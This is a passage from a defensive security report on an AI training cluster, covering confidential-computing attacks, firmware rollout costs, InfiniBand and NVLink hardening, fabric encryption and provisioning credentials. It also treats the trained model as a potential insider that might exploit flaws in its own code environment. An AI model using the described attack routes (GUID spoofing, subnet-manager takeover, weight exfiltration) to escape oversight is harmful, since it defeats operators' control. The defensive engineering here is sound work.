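In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on CPU confidential computing, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses a small, cheap device placed between a processor and its memory modules. The affected processors encrypt memory, but the encryption has weaknesses that someone with access to this connection can exploit. TEE.fail recovered the keys that CPUs use to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key could get a key server to accept an unprotected machine as safe,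 and TEE.fail showed that this also undermines the guarantees of GPU confidential computing.

Intel and AMD do not promise to stop this kind of attack. Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package, and CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled person with physical access can get around a root of trust on a separate chip. Confidential computing therefore does not reliably keep out a data centre operator whose technicians can open the servers. It remains useful against an intruder who controls only a BMC or the host's operating system.

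The key server should accept attestations only from the operator's registered devices, and only over the cluster's internal network, to make forged attestations harder to use. Trays also need locks, cameras and two-person access.

Some attacks on memory need no physical access. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which Rowhammer, which corrupts stored data by repeatedly accessing memory, substantially reduced the accuracy of models on GPUs. The attack doesn't change the firmware, so attestation would not reveal it.

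### From delivery to a trial group

The best time to check a rack is before it joins any cluster network. The manufacturer should send a list of serial numbers and device certificates separately from the shipment, and the operator should compare every part against it. Staff should then install the approved firmware, restart the rack from cold and check the measurements. At half an hour per rack, checking all 224 racks one after another would take 112 hours. Parts returned from repair should go through the same process.

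At this stage, Caliptra also lets the owner protect a chip in case someone copied its factory secret before delivery. The owner can write new random values into the chip's fuses, which give it an identity that the thief cannot reproduce. There are only two slots for these values, so a second-hand buyer may find none left. CHIPS Alliance warns that a thief with the factory secret could try to register a false identity during this step, which is a good reason to do it on an isolated network.

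A firmware update should start on one tray and then move to one rack. The trial tray should have the cluster's real settings, because new firmware may misread settings that an older version saved. The trial can include these tests:

- Cut the power during the update, since NIST's draft requires the update mechanism to survive that.
- Try to install the previous version, if the new one is supposed to block it.
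- Run the same short training job before and after, and compare its speed and results.
- Check the new measurements against the manufacturer's values, not just the version number that the device reports.

A week is a reasonable length for a routine trial. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the operator can shorten the trial to a day and restrict access to the affected devices in the meantime.

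The machine that distributes the update to the rest of the cluster does not have to be fully trustworthy, because under NIST's draft each device checks its own updates. An intruder on a management node could still withhold an update or send an old version, so the verifier should run on a different machine.

### The cost of updating 224 racks

The operator can stop every rack at once or update about 5% of them at a time. Five per cent of 224 is 11.2, so this example uses groups of 11 racks, which makes 21 groups with only four racks in the last. It assumes that:

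- an update takes a rack out of service for two hours, including the restart and the checks
- the job stops just after saving a checkpoint, so no training is lost
- stopping and restarting the job takes ten minutes each time the set of racks changes
- a GPU-hour costs $3.

Stopping all 16,128 GPUs for two hours to update them loses 32,256 GPU-hours, and the ten-minute restart brings the total to 34,944. Updating in groups still takes each rack out for two hours, so it saves no GPU-hours on the update itself, and it adds more restarts.

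| Method | GPU-hours lost | Cost | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| All racks at once | 34,944 | $105,000 | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Groups of 11, job continues on the other racks | 91,392 | $274,000 | 45 hours 40 minutes |
| Groups of 11, job normally leaves 11 racks spare | 51,120 | $153,000 | 45 hours 20 minutes |
| Groups of 11, job needs every rack | 680,064 | $2.04 million | 42 hours 10 minutes |

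The third row leaves out the capacity held in spare racks, which is 19,008 GPU-hours a day, though the operator needs some spares anyway to replace failed hardware. The last row shows that a rolling update makes no sense for a job that cannot run on fewer racks, because the whole cluster waits while each group updates.

Stopping everything loses the fewest GPU-hours of any method in the table, provided the update works. Suppose a faulty update disables every rack that receives it for a day. Updating all the racks at once would then lose 387,072 GPU-hours, compared with 19,008 for one group of 11 racks. On average, the rolling update loses fewer GPU-hours than the method in the second row if the chance of such a failure is above about 15%. If repairs took a week, that threshold would be about 2%. A good trial should bring the risk below 15%, but getting it below 2% may be difficult for firmware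 that can leave a tray unable to start.

For routine updates, it is probably best to use spare racks and wait for hardware failures to stop the job. Failures happen about once a day, and the operator can swap in a group of updated racks each time. The 20 swaps would then add almost no cost but take about 20 days. For a serious flaw that attackers can reach over the network, a two-hour stop after a short trial is probably worth the $105,000 it would cost.

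### When a machine changes tenant

A customer who rents a whole server may have enough access to alter its firmware. Guo and Tomlinson warn that this kind of rental makes attacks on start-up firmware feasible, so the operator should recheck each tray before the next customer gets it.

The tray first needs a full power cycle, so that its devices measure their firmware again. Staff or software then compare the measurements with the approved list, reinstall the firmware on parts that cannot attest, reset the BMC's accounts and settings, and confirm that the GPUs' memory is clear. If this takes half an hour for a rack of 72 GPUs, the rack loses 36 GPU-hours each time it changes hands. That is 0.3% of its capacity if it changes hands weekly, and about 2% if daily.

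The invented cluster has no outside customers, but a server that has run the model's own code should go through the same check before it does anything more sensitive.

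## Securing the switches that connect the GPUs

A server running approved firmware can still attack its neighbours over the GPU fabric, which carries far too much traffic for firewalls to inspect. So the network adapters and switches have to enforce rules about which machines can exchange data, and a few management programs set those rules. The hypothetical cluster uses NVLink inside each rack and either InfiniBand or Ethernet between racks.

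### How the subnet manager runs InfiniBand

An InfiniBand subnet manager finds every adapter and switch on the fabric, assigns addresses, and loads routes into the switches. It then keeps scanning for changes, such as a server that has restarted. A server cannot choose its own address or add itself to a group of machines. NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* presents this central control as a security feature, which is true as long as no attacker controls the subnet manager.

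Devices use keys to decide which commands and messages to accept.

| Key | What it controls | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Management key (M_Key) | Changes to a port's settings | Subnet manager |
| Subnet manager key (SM_Key) | Which standby manager can take over | Administrator |
| Partition key (P_Key) | Which machines can exchange data | Subnet manager |
| Queue key (Q_Key) | Messages sent without a connection | The communicating programs |
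| Memory keys (L_Key and R_Key) | Local and remote access to a region of memory | The machine that owns the memory |

These keys are access tokens and don't encrypt anything. The sender includes the key in its message, and the receiver compares it with its own copy, so anyone who can read the traffic can read the keys too. NVIDIA says this in its guide. In a 2026 announcement, however, it described tenants with different partition keys as "cryptographically" separated, which is wrong because comparing two numbers involves no cryptography.

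Guessing a 64-bit management key is impractical, since trying every value at a billion guesses a second would take about 585 years. The key's protection settings are a more likely weakness. At protection level 0, a device reveals its management key to anyone who asks for the port's details. At level 1, it hides the key but still answers queries, and at level 2, it rejects every command that lacks the right key.

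The lease period is harder to choose. When a device receives a command with the wrong key, it alerts the subnet manager and starts a timer for the lease period. If no reply comes before the timer runs out, the device drops its protection so that a replacement manager can take over. NVIDIA recommends 60 seconds. A lease of zero never expires, so the device stays protected, but an operator who lost the manager's records might then have to reset thousands of devices individually. With a 60-second lease, the standby manager should take over well within a minute, and the operator should test that it does.

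### Hardening steps and Oracle's experience

NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* start with the default partition, which every device belongs to so that the subnet manager can reach it. Full members of a partition can communicate with every other member, while limited members can communicate only with full members. Servers should be limited members of the default partition. If they are full members, they can all reach each other through it, whatever other partitions the operator has created.

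Every device should also have its own random management key. According to Oracle, most operators use one key for the whole fabric. If that key leaked in the hypothetical cluster, it would work on all 16,128 adapters and 1,260 switches. Oracle gives each device a different key and replaces them all daily, the interval NVIDIA recommends. For 17,388 devices, that means one new key about every five seconds, which the subnet manager can handle automatically.

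To keep out a rogue subnet manager, the operator sets a random SM_Key and lists the devices allowed to run a manager. Oracle also gives its own manager the highest priority, because the manager with the highest priority is the active one.

The SMP firewall makes an adapter's firmware block subnet-management packets (SMPs) from the server's operating system. It should be on for every server that does not run the subnet manager. Partition keys do not apply to these packets, so without the firewall only the management keys protect the fabric's settings. Someone with root access might turn the firewall off, so Oracle locks it with a private key before handing a server to a customer.

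The subnet manager recognizes each adapter by its GUID, a 64-bit hardware identifier. Oracle found that a customer with root access can change an adapter's GUID, although NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* describes forging one as "nearly impossible". If two adapters have the same GUID, the subnet manager may disable both, so an attacker could disconnect a victim and halt its job by copying its adapter's GUID.

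The remedy is a topology file that lists the GUID of the device that belongs on each switch port. The subnet manager then disables only the port where the wrong GUID appears. Oracle collects the GUIDs while its suppliers test the racks in the factory, then generates the file from its inventory. The hypothetical cluster has 48,384 fabric links, and the file must be updated whenever an adapter is replaced, so maintaining it by hand is unrealistic. An outdated file would keep a healthy replacement adapter offline.

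The subnet manager also needs protection from floods of requests. It cannot block all messages from servers, because they have to query it about paths and services. Oracle limits both the total number of requests and the number from each server.

Oracle is describing its own product and gives no results from an outside test. But its design assumes a capable attacker, because its customers have root access to whole servers. A model that runs its own code could gain similar access by exploiting a flaw, so the same measures also make sense on a cluster with one owner.

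### NVIDIA's one-click profiles

Setting all this by hand leaves room for mistakes. In 2026 NVIDIA added three security profiles to UFM, the software that usually runs the subnet manager:

- General has basic settings for a cluster with one tenant.
- Bare Metal Cloud separates tenants with partition keys.
- Secured Bare Metal Cloud adds random keys for every kind of management message, access control by GUID and limits on management traffic.

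NVIDIA says a profile takes minutes to apply instead of hours or days. The Secured Bare Metal Cloud profile is a better choice for the invented cluster than General, even though General's label fits, because the model will run its own code. NVIDIA's description of the Secured Bare Metal Cloud profile does not mention the topology file or the SMP firewall, so the operator should check both separately.

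UFM can also generate a report that checks the fabric's security settings and partitions and lists errors and warnings, according to NVIDIA's *Security Tab*. The report is useful for finding mistakes, but an intruder who controls UFM could falsify it.

NVIDIA's Infra Controller, which assigns servers to tenants, provides a second check. By default, it compares UFM's partitions with the assignments in its own database every 60 seconds and reverses unexpected changes, according to NVIDIA's page on InfiniBand partitions. It also raises an alert if a server has full membership of the default partition. But it relies on UFM to report the fabric's state accurately, so nightly reachability tests like those on the management network are worth running between partitions too.

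### An example with two tenants

Suppose the company lends 16 of its 224 racks, containing 1,152 GPUs, to a research partner and trains its own model on the other 14,976 GPUs. The subnet manager assigns partition 0x0101 to the company and 0x0102 to the partner.

A partition key has 16 bits. The lower 15 identify the partition, and the top bit is 1 for a full member, so full members hold 0x8101 or 0x8102. All servers also hold 0x7FFF, the limited version of the default key. Two keys match if their lower 15 bits are the same and at least one belongs to a full member.

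Now suppose an intruder gains root access to one of the partner's servers.

| What the intruder tries | Do partition keys stop it? |
|---|---|
| Sending data to the company's GPUs with the partner's key | Yes, the keys do not match |
| Sending data with the company's key | Yes, the first switch rejects a key its port does not hold |
| Using the default partition | Yes, both servers are limited members |
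| Copying the GUID of a company adapter | No, this needs the topology file |
| Posing as the subnet manager | No, this needs management keys and the SMP firewall |
| Congesting switches that both tenants use | No |
| Reading traffic on a compromised switch | No, the traffic is unencrypted |

The second row depends on both the switches and the adapters checking partition keys. The operator can turn the switches' check on or off, and it should be on because it still works if someone tampers with a server's adapter.

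Partition keys do not stop an intruder who controls the subnet manager. The intruder can add the partner's adapters to the company's partition, and every check then passes because the switches and adapters compare keys with tables that the subnet manager wrote. Management keys do not help either, since the subnet manager holds them all. Even if the Infra Controller reversed the change after 60 seconds, one 400-gigabit adapter could receive 3 terabytes in that time, more than the 2-terabyte model. The intruder would still need valid memory keys to read a GPU's memory directly.

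For a long loan, the company could give the partner separate switches and a separate subnet manager. With the same port counts as before, the partner's racks would need at least 54 switches and the company's 1,170. The total of 1,224 is slightly below the original 1,260 because the partner's small fabric needs only two tiers. The company could no longer reassign racks without moving cables.

### Who controls NVLink partitions

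NVLink has partitions too, and a mistake there has more direct consequences because GPUs in the same partition can share memory. On GB200 racks, three programs make up the control plane (NVIDIA, 2025). The NMX controller accepts requests from administrators, Fabric Manager sets up the GPUs and switches, and a version of the InfiniBand subnet manager manages the switch chips. Together they use partition keys and routing to confine each GPU's memory access to its own partition.

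By default, all 72 GPUs in a rack are in one partition, which suits jobs that use whole racks. An administrator can divide a rack among tenants, but each GPU can be in only one partition at a time.

An intruder who took over the NMX controller could delete a partition, ending the job running in it, or move a GPU into another tenant's partition. NVLink carries about 0.9 terabytes a second in each direction, so a GPU could receive 2 terabytes in just over two seconds, and detecting the change afterwards would be too late to prevent a theft.

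A partition cannot extend beyond its NVLink domain, which is one rack in the invented cluster. Taking over one rack's controller therefore affects only 72 GPUs, or 0.45% of the total. The software that manages all 224 controllers is a bigger risk. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* explains that the Infra Controller uses the same certificate and private key for every NMX controller, so an attacker who stole that key and had access to the management network could command them all.

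According to NVIDIA's *NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation*, the management connection can run unencrypted, with TLS, or with mutual TLS. TLS is the encryption that secure websites use. Ordinary TLS verifies only the controller's identity, while mutual TLS also verifies the management software's. Operators should require mutual TLS and, if the software supports it, keep the private key in hardware.

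The controller runs as an application on the switch's own processor, according to NVIDIA's *Cluster Management*. A flaw in the switch's operating system could therefore expose the controller.

The Infra Controller checks NVLink partitions about once a minute but skips racks where its own records have not changed. It fully checks each rack only every ten minutes by default, so a change made directly on an NMX controller could last up to ten minutes. Operators can turn off skipping, and checking all 224 racks every minute may be practical, since NVIDIA reports that a pass over 556 simulated racks took 27 to 33 seconds.

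Two other settings affect isolation:

- **Extended GPU memory** lets GPUs use part of the CPU's memory. Two GPUs attached to the same CPU can then reach the same memory even if they are in different partitions. NVIDIA recommends the feature only when whole trays belong to one partition.
- **Partition type** determines what happens when technicians replace a tray. If a partition identifies GPUs by location, a new tray in the same slot joins automatically. If an administrator's partition identifies them by serial identifier, somebody has to add the new GPUs, which gives the operator a chance to check their firmware first.

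### How one server can stall an Ethernet fabric

RDMA over Ethernet, usually called RoCE, performs poorly when packets are lost, because the sender typically resends everything from the missing packet onwards. Operators therefore often use priority-based flow control to avoid losses. When a device's buffer for one class of traffic is nearly full, the device signals its neighbour to pause that class.

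A pause can spread from switch to switch. If one server stops accepting data, its switch has to hold the packets addressed to it. When the switch's buffer fills, it pauses the switches sending to it, and their buffers fill in turn. Eventually, servers unrelated to the original problem stop sending too. At 400 gigabits a second, a 100-megabyte buffer (an assumed size) fills in two milliseconds. A faulty adapter that keeps sending pause messages can therefore halt much of a fabric before anyone could react, and an intruder who controls an adapter might do the same deliberately.

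Many switches have a watchdog that detects a queue stuck in a pause, then discards its packets or ignores the pause messages. The operator should turn the watchdog on and test it with a deliberately misconfigured server before training begins. Storage and management traffic should not share the paused traffic class.

Ultra Ethernet, a newer industry specification for AI and supercomputer networks, has congestion control designed for networks that sometimes drop packets, according to *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025). It detects losses quickly and can accept packets out of order, so a switch can discard traffic for a stuck server instead of pausing all the traffic behind it. The designers have so far tested the congestion control in simulation.

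Ultra Ethernet also has an optional credit system, in which a device sends data only when the next device has announced free space. This uses less buffer memory than pausing and is easier to configure, but the security problem remains, because a device can block its neighbour by never announcing free space. InfiniBand also uses credits, so congestion can spread there too.

Some interference happens inside the adapter, where flow control doesn't help. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) tested attacks between containers (isolated programs sharing one server) on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 adapter. One container could cut another's bandwidth by up to 93.9% and increase its latency 1,117-fold. Giving each server to a single job, as training clusters usually do, avoids this.

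### The switch operating system and signed configuration

A switch is also a computer, with an operating system, administrator accounts and a management interface. An intruder with administrator access could copy traffic to another port, change routes or remove the rules that separate tenants. Switches need the same precautions as BMCs: a separate management network, unique credentials, few services and verified firmware.

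When Oracle admits a server to an Ethernet fabric, it configures the switch port using the cluster assignment held in its control plane. The switches enforce the separation between clusters, so an intruder with root access to a server cannot remove it from there. The separation therefore depends on protecting the switch configuration.

Signing the configuration makes unauthorized changes easier to find. One workable process has four steps:

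1. An engineer proposes a change, and a second engineer approves it.
2. A build server generates each switch's settings from a common template and signs them with a key held in separate hardware.
3. A deployment program checks the signature and installs the settings.
4. Another machine regularly reads the settings back from all 1,260 switches and compares them with the signed versions.

Comparing switch configurations to detect unapproved changes works well on a training cluster because its leaf switches should differ only in details such as names and addresses. Emergency repairs are harder to handle, since an engineer fixing an outage may change a switch directly, which will raise an alarm. The operator should allow such changes but require someone to sign or remove them within a day.

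A compromised switch can report false settings, so the operator also needs to verify its firmware through attestation and send test packets between servers that should be unable to reach each other.

### What researchers have found in RDMA

In 2020, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues pointed out that access tokens give weak protection against an attacker inside the network, who can read the tokens and alter messages in transit. If a message carries program code, altering it could let the attacker run code on the receiving machine. They proposed sRDMA, a protocol that encrypts and authenticates messages in the network card.

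*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) examined both InfiniBand and RoCE and demonstrated forged messages, unauthorized memory access and denial of service by attackers on the network and on servers. Taranov (2021) summarized the work in a talk as ten vulnerabilities, six working attacks and eight possible remedies. These results are hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's claim that memory keys prevent unauthorized access "even in the face of an active attack". The research is five years old, and newer adapters may have fixed some of the flaws, but InfiniBand still relies on unencrypted tokens.

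*NeVerMore* (2022) showed that an ordinary user could insert messages into the RDMA connections of other programs on the same server, even when IPsec, a common encryption standard, protected the traffic between servers. The operating system normally prevents this for other network traffic, but RDMA bypasses the operating system. Untrusted code should therefore not share a server with anything sensitive.

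Xing, Hsu and colleagues built Bedrock, which puts the defences in programmable switches. The switches verify the source of RDMA messages, control access and keep logs. They reported that RDMA still ran at full speed, with no changes to the servers' adapters or software. Bedrock would help against a compromised server but depends on the switch being trustworthy.

Encryption has become more practical since then. Many RDMA cards now have their own encryption hardware, according to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), and the designers of Ultra Ethernet drew on both sRDMA and ReDMArk. But *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) and *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) still describe standard RDMA as lacking encryption.

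### Encrypting links or connections

Encryption matters on a GPU fabric because the traffic can reveal the model. Some training methods split the weights among GPUs and send them across the fabric in every step, so a tap on one link could capture much of the model over time.

MACsec encrypts each Ethernet link between two neighbouring devices. According to *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN* (2026), a paper about networks in cars, the devices on a link share a long-term key and derive short-lived traffic keys from it. The long-term key can come from an 802.1X login, or an administrator can install it in advance. Each switch decrypts a packet when it arrives and encrypts it again for the next link. MACsec therefore protects against someone who taps a cable, but a compromised switch can read and change everything that passes through it.

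PSP, a protocol from Google, encrypts traffic between the network cards at each end of a connection without using the server's CPU. Ultra Ethernet also encrypts traffic end to end, but it groups cards into a secure domain whose members share a key. A key manager distributes this key and replaces it when membership changes.

| | MACsec | PSP | Ultra Ethernet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it encrypts | One link at a time | A connection between two cards | Traffic among a group of cards |
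| Where the keys are | Cards and every switch on the path | The cards at both ends | Every card in the group, and the key manager |
| What a compromised switch can read | Everything | Addresses, packet sizes and timing | The same, plus any headers left unencrypted for network management |

With either kind of end-to-end encryption, a compromised switch can still drop or delay packets. Ultra Ethernet also leaves congestion marks unauthenticated, because switches must be able to add them. A compromised switch could add false marks to slow a job down.

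The shared key is Ultra Ethernet's main weakness. An intruder who extracts it from one card could read the whole domain's traffic, so each job should have its own domain. The key manager is also a very valuable target, like the subnet manager on InfiniBand.

Encryption adds little data to each packet. Ultra Ethernet's encryption adds 28 bytes, or 32 in some configurations, which is about 0.7% of a packet carrying 4,096 bytes of data. MACsec and PSP also add a few dozen bytes. The effect on speed depends on the network card, so the operator should run the same training job with encryption on and off before buying thousands of cards.

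Key replacement is harder at this scale. The Ultra Ethernet design limits a key to between 2^27 and 2^34.5 packets, depending on the security assumptions. A 400-gigabit card sends about 12 million packets of that size a second, so it would reach the higher limit in 34 minutes. If all 16,128 cards used the domain key directly, together they would reach that limit in about an eighth of a second. Ultra Ethernet avoids this by letting each card derive its own key from the domain key and change it automatically as it sends more packets.

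End-to-end encryption also conflicts with NVIDIA's SHARP, which speeds up training by having InfiniBand switches add up gradients to reduce traffic. Switches cannot usefully add encrypted gradients that they cannot decrypt. An operator who wants a similar speedup on an encrypted fabric has to give the switches keys, and a compromised switch could then read that traffic.

None of these three methods works on an InfiniBand fabric. An operator who chooses InfiniBand has to either encrypt data in software, which takes processing time, or trust the switches and cables. Trusting them may be reasonable in a locked building with one tenant. For an operator who expects a capable state to compromise a switch, encryption is probably the best security reason to choose Ethernet between racks, provided the network cards can encrypt at full speed.

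### Training across two sites

A company that outgrows one building may train a model at two sites at once. The traffic between them crosses fibre that outsiders can reach and often passes through a telecommunications company's equipment, so it needs encryption even if the operator accepts unencrypted traffic inside each building.

MACsec suits a private fibre with the company's own switches at both ends. If the carrier's switches handle the packets in between, the company's devices may not be direct neighbours, and an encrypted tunnel such as IPsec is usually simpler. Encrypting between the network cards as well would protect the data from a compromised switch at the edge of either site.

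A link between sites is also a high-capacity route for data to leave. Ten 400-gigabit connections could carry a 2-terabyte model in four seconds, so the outbound limits that protect a single site cannot apply to this link. The operator has to treat both sites as one enclosure and enforce the limits at its outer edge. The link should connect only to the fabric at the other site, because a thief will use whichever site has weaker outbound limits.

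Flow control also needs more buffer space over long distances. A switch that signals its neighbour to pause needs room for everything that arrives before the pause takes effect. At 400 gigabits a second, each port needs about 50 kilobytes inside a building, where the round trip takes one microsecond. Between sites 100 kilometres apart, the round trip takes about a millisecond, and each port needs about 50 megabytes. A protocol that tolerates lost packets is usually more practical on the longer link.

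On InfiniBand, each site should have its own subnet manager, with routers joining the two fabrics, so that an intruder who takes over one manager does not automatically control the other. The two managers should have different keys and administrator accounts; otherwise one stolen login could open both.

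## Protecting the software that provisions servers and schedules jobs

The software that assigns servers to jobs already has the fabric manager's password, so an intruder who takes over that software may be able to change the partitions on a GPU fabric without attacking the fabric manager. The same software can install operating systems, change BMC passwords and switch racks off. NVIDIA's Infra Controller, or NICo, is a useful example because its code and documentation are public. *What is NICo?* describes it as a set of small services that run on at least three machines inside the data centre they manage.

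### From bare machine to running job

Provisioning turns an empty server into one that can run jobs. With the Infra Controller, a new compute tray goes through roughly these steps:

1. The tray's BMC requests an address on the out-of-band network. The switches forward the request to the Infra Controller, which compares the tray with a list of expected equipment.
2. The Infra Controller logs in to the BMC through Redfish, takes over its passwords and checks the firmware. It also installs software on the tray's DPUs.
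3. The tray starts over the network with a temporary program that lists its hardware and runs tests. If the operator has turned attestation on, the tray has to pass that too.
4. An administrator assigns the tray to the training cluster. A boot server sends it an operating system, the DPUs fetch their network rules, and the fabric manager adds the tray's adapters to the right partition.
5. The tray joins the scheduler's list of available servers.
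6. A researcher submits a job. The scheduler checks the researcher's identity and quota, chooses servers and starts the program on each one.
7. The program presents a credential to the storage system and opens the training data and the latest checkpoint.

Guo and Tomlinson name two common schedulers, Slurm and Kubernetes. Slurm comes from supercomputing and runs a queue of jobs. Kubernetes starts programs in containers and is increasingly common in AI data centres. The Infra Controller runs on Kubernetes, so a site may have one Kubernetes cluster for management and another for research. The two clusters should not share machines, because an intruder who broke out of a job's container could then be on the same machine as the BMC passwords. NVIDIA's Mission Control keeps the two clusters separate, and NVIDIA's *Kubernetes Security Hardening* covers extra network rules for each.

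### What the credentials can do

| Software | Credentials or rights | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Infra Controller | BMC passwords, fabric manager login, key for the NVLink controllers | Switch off, reflash or wipe any tray, and change partitions |
| Boot server | Images and start-up scripts for every tray | Install an altered operating system |
| Kubernetes | Control of every container and its secrets | Run programs on any server and read the jobs' credentials |
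| Slurm | Permission to start programs as any user | Cancel jobs or run programs on every server |
| Storage access service | Permission to read and write checkpoints | Copy or delete the model |

The Infra Controller holds so many credentials because it has to prepare and reset servers without waiting for a person. In the GB200 version of the invented cluster, it would manage the passwords of 12,096 BMCs. It keeps these passwords in Vault, a program for storing secrets. A second program copies some other credentials, including those for the database, from Vault into Kubernetes, where anyone with sufficient rights can read them.

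A single request can switch off every rack at a site (NVIDIA's *Rack-Level Administration*). A firmware update request goes to all racks if the sender leaves out the filter (NVIDIA's *Firmware Updates*), so a careless engineer could do as much harm as an attacker. Releasing a tray at the end of a job restarts it and erases its drives (NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup*), so a malicious wipe could look like routine cleanup.

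The Infra Controller's main interface has only two roles, one for infrastructure operators and one for tenants. NVIDIA's *Authentication and Authorization* adds that a service account, meant for automated programs, gets both. An engineer who needs to restart one machine must have the infrastructure role, which also allows firmware updates on every rack.

A lower-level interface offers finer control, with separate permission for each function. But the sample policy in NVIDIA's *NICo Admin CLI*, in a version from June 2026, ends with a rule that lets any client with a trusted certificate call every function. The file includes a comment to remove this rule eventually. An operator who copied the sample unchanged would let even the service that assigns network addresses wipe servers. There is also a "permissive mode" for setting up the system, which logs forbidden requests but allows them. It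 should be off before the first real job runs.

Slurm usually authenticates users with MUNGE, a program that relies on one secret key stored on every server. Someone with root access to a single server can copy the key and impersonate any user on the cluster, including an administrator. Jobs should therefore never have root access, and the operator should replace the key whenever a server may have been compromised.

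### Flaws and intrusions since 2025

Many of the recent flaws let a program escape from its container and take over the server underneath.

| Disclosed | Software | Effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2025-23359) | Container escape, through a gap in an earlier fix | 1.17.4 |
| March 2025 | ingress-nginx, which routes web traffic into Kubernetes (CVE-2025-1974) | Control of the Kubernetes cluster without a login | 1.11.5 and 1.12.1 |
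| May 2025 | Slurm's accounting system (CVE-2025-43904) | A project coordinator could make another user an administrator | 23.11.11, 24.05.8 and 24.11.5 |
| July 2025 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2025-23266) | Container escape, with root access to the server | 1.17.8 |
| November 2025 | runc, which starts most containers (three flaws) | Container escape | 1.2.8 and 1.3.3 |

The two NVIDIA flaws matter most here because the Container Toolkit gives containers access to GPUs. Wiz, the security company that found the July flaw, estimated that 37% of cloud environments were vulnerable. Its estimate for ingress-nginx was 43%, with more than 6,500 Kubernetes clusters exposed to the internet. These figures describe cloud customers in general, and a training cluster with one owner may not run ingress-nginx. If it does, the operator should replace ingress-nginx, because the Kubernetes project announced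 that maintenance would end in March 2026.

In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that criminals were hijacking clusters that run Ray, a program that schedules AI jobs across servers, to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, which is not the number hijacked. The attackers used a weakness from 2023 that let anyone who could connect to Ray submit jobs. Ray's developers do not regard this as a flaw; they expected operators to keep Ray on a private network. Newer versions can require a token, but operators have to turn that on.

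Container escapes are common enough that an operator should assume one will eventually succeed. If each server runs only one job, an intruder who escapes a container won't find another tenant's data on that server. The remaining protections limit what the intruder can do next.

### Separate controllers for groups of racks

The operator could divide the 224 racks into seven groups of 32, each with its own Infra Controller and passwords. An intruder who took over one controller could then wipe 576 trays instead of all 4,032. Each controller runs on three machines, so this would require 21 machines instead of three, a small expense compared with 16,128 GPUs.

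Even with the split, a training job that spans all seven groups would stop if any one of them did. The Infra Controller also removes any InfiniBand adapter it does not recognize from the partitions it manages, according to NVIDIA, so seven controllers sharing one partition would probably keep removing each other's adapters. The operator would have to manage that partition separately.

A shared front end can also undo the separation. NVIDIA lets several controllers connect to one central service, which can run in a public cloud. This is convenient, but an attacker who steals one administrator login there could reach all seven groups.

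### Short-lived credentials for one action

Ideally, an engineer who has to restart tray 1,873 should get a credential that works only for that command on that tray and expires after ten minutes. The Infra Controller does not offer such credentials. Its lower-level interface can restrict a certificate to certain functions, but the documented rules don't restrict it to certain machines, and the sample certificates last a year.

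An operator can fill the gap with a broker, a small service that holds the powerful certificate and checks each command before passing it on. The broker becomes a valuable target, but it is easier to defend than a full provisioning system because it can be a few thousand lines of code that do one thing.

Training jobs need limited credentials too. The Infra Controller can give programs on a server short-lived tokens that prove their identity, according to NVIDIA's *Day 0 Machine Identity Configuration*. If the storage system accepts these tokens, it can restrict each job to its own checkpoints. A run that lasts weeks has to renew its token many times and could lose its next checkpoint if the token service is down.

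Some credentials are hard to replace often. According to NVIDIA's release notes, version 2.1 of the Infra Controller can change BMC passwords automatically, but only while a machine is not assigned to anyone. On a cluster that is always training, this can happen only between runs or while trays are out for repair. The notes also list a known problem in which the software cannot automatically replace an NVLink switch's certificate after it expires. Operators should therefore set an alarm to go off well before any certificate expires.

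### Signed images and settings

The Infra Controller's boot server sends operating systems and start-up scripts over unencrypted HTTP, so an intruder on that network might alter them in transit. An intruder who controls the boot server could replace them. Encryption would help only in the first case, but a signature check on the tray would help in both, provided the signing key is not kept on the boot server.

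Secure Boot performs part of this check, and NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* adds measured boot in case someone steals a signing key. But Secure Boot usually verifies nothing beyond the kernel, so the operator also has to sign the rest of the image and the start-up script, and include a program that verifies them in the part Secure Boot covers.

Checksums are a poor substitute for signatures. NVIDIA's sample configuration for host firmware uses MD5, an old algorithm that lets attackers create two different files with the same checksum. Even with a stronger algorithm, an intruder who can edit the firmware catalogue can change both the file and its checksum.

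Kubernetes can reject any job whose container image lacks a valid signature. NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices* for its Run:ai scheduling software describes similar rules that apply however a researcher submits a job. These rules only apply at submission, so a signed program can still download unsigned code after it starts, unless the network blocks the download.

### Approval by two people

Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person give final approval for critical actions in an AI data centre. Their main example is putting the wrong model into service, and they do not specify that two people must approve. For a command that could wipe the cluster, requiring a second person is worth the delay, because one stolen login or one angry administrator would no longer be enough to run it.

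The approver should see the full list of affected trays, because an empty filter may look harmless on screen. The approval should cover only that exact command and expire within minutes. It must also happen outside the Infra Controller, for example in the broker, because an intruder who controls the Infra Controller could skip a check inside it. An AI agent that manages jobs may request such a command but should not count as one of the two people.

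If a cluster needs 20 tray repairs a day and each one requires approval, people will soon approve them without reading. One engineer should be able to do a routine repair alone, and a second person's approval should be required only for changes to many machines or to the security settings. Safety shutdowns should also be exempt, so that anyone who notices coolant leaking in a rack can switch that rack off at once.

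Default roles can weaken a rule that two people must approve destructive commands. NVIDIA's Mission Control includes software that automatically tests and repairs hardware, and NVIDIA notes that new users can administer and configure that software unless someone changes the default. With such defaults, almost any two employees could approve a destructive command.

### Limiting how many machines a command can reach

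Approval does not help if an intruder gets around it, so the cluster also needs a limit that applies to everyone. Suppose that destructive commands can affect at most 2% of compute trays in any ten minutes:

0.02 × 4,032 = 80.64, so the limit is 80 trays

An intruder then starts wiping the cluster as fast as the limit allows.

| When staff stop the wipe | Trays lost | Share of the cluster |
|---|---|---|
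| Within 10 minutes | 80 | 2% |
| Just before 30 minutes | 240 | 6% |
| Just before 1 hour | 480 | 12% |
| After 8 hours 20 minutes | 4,032 | 100% |

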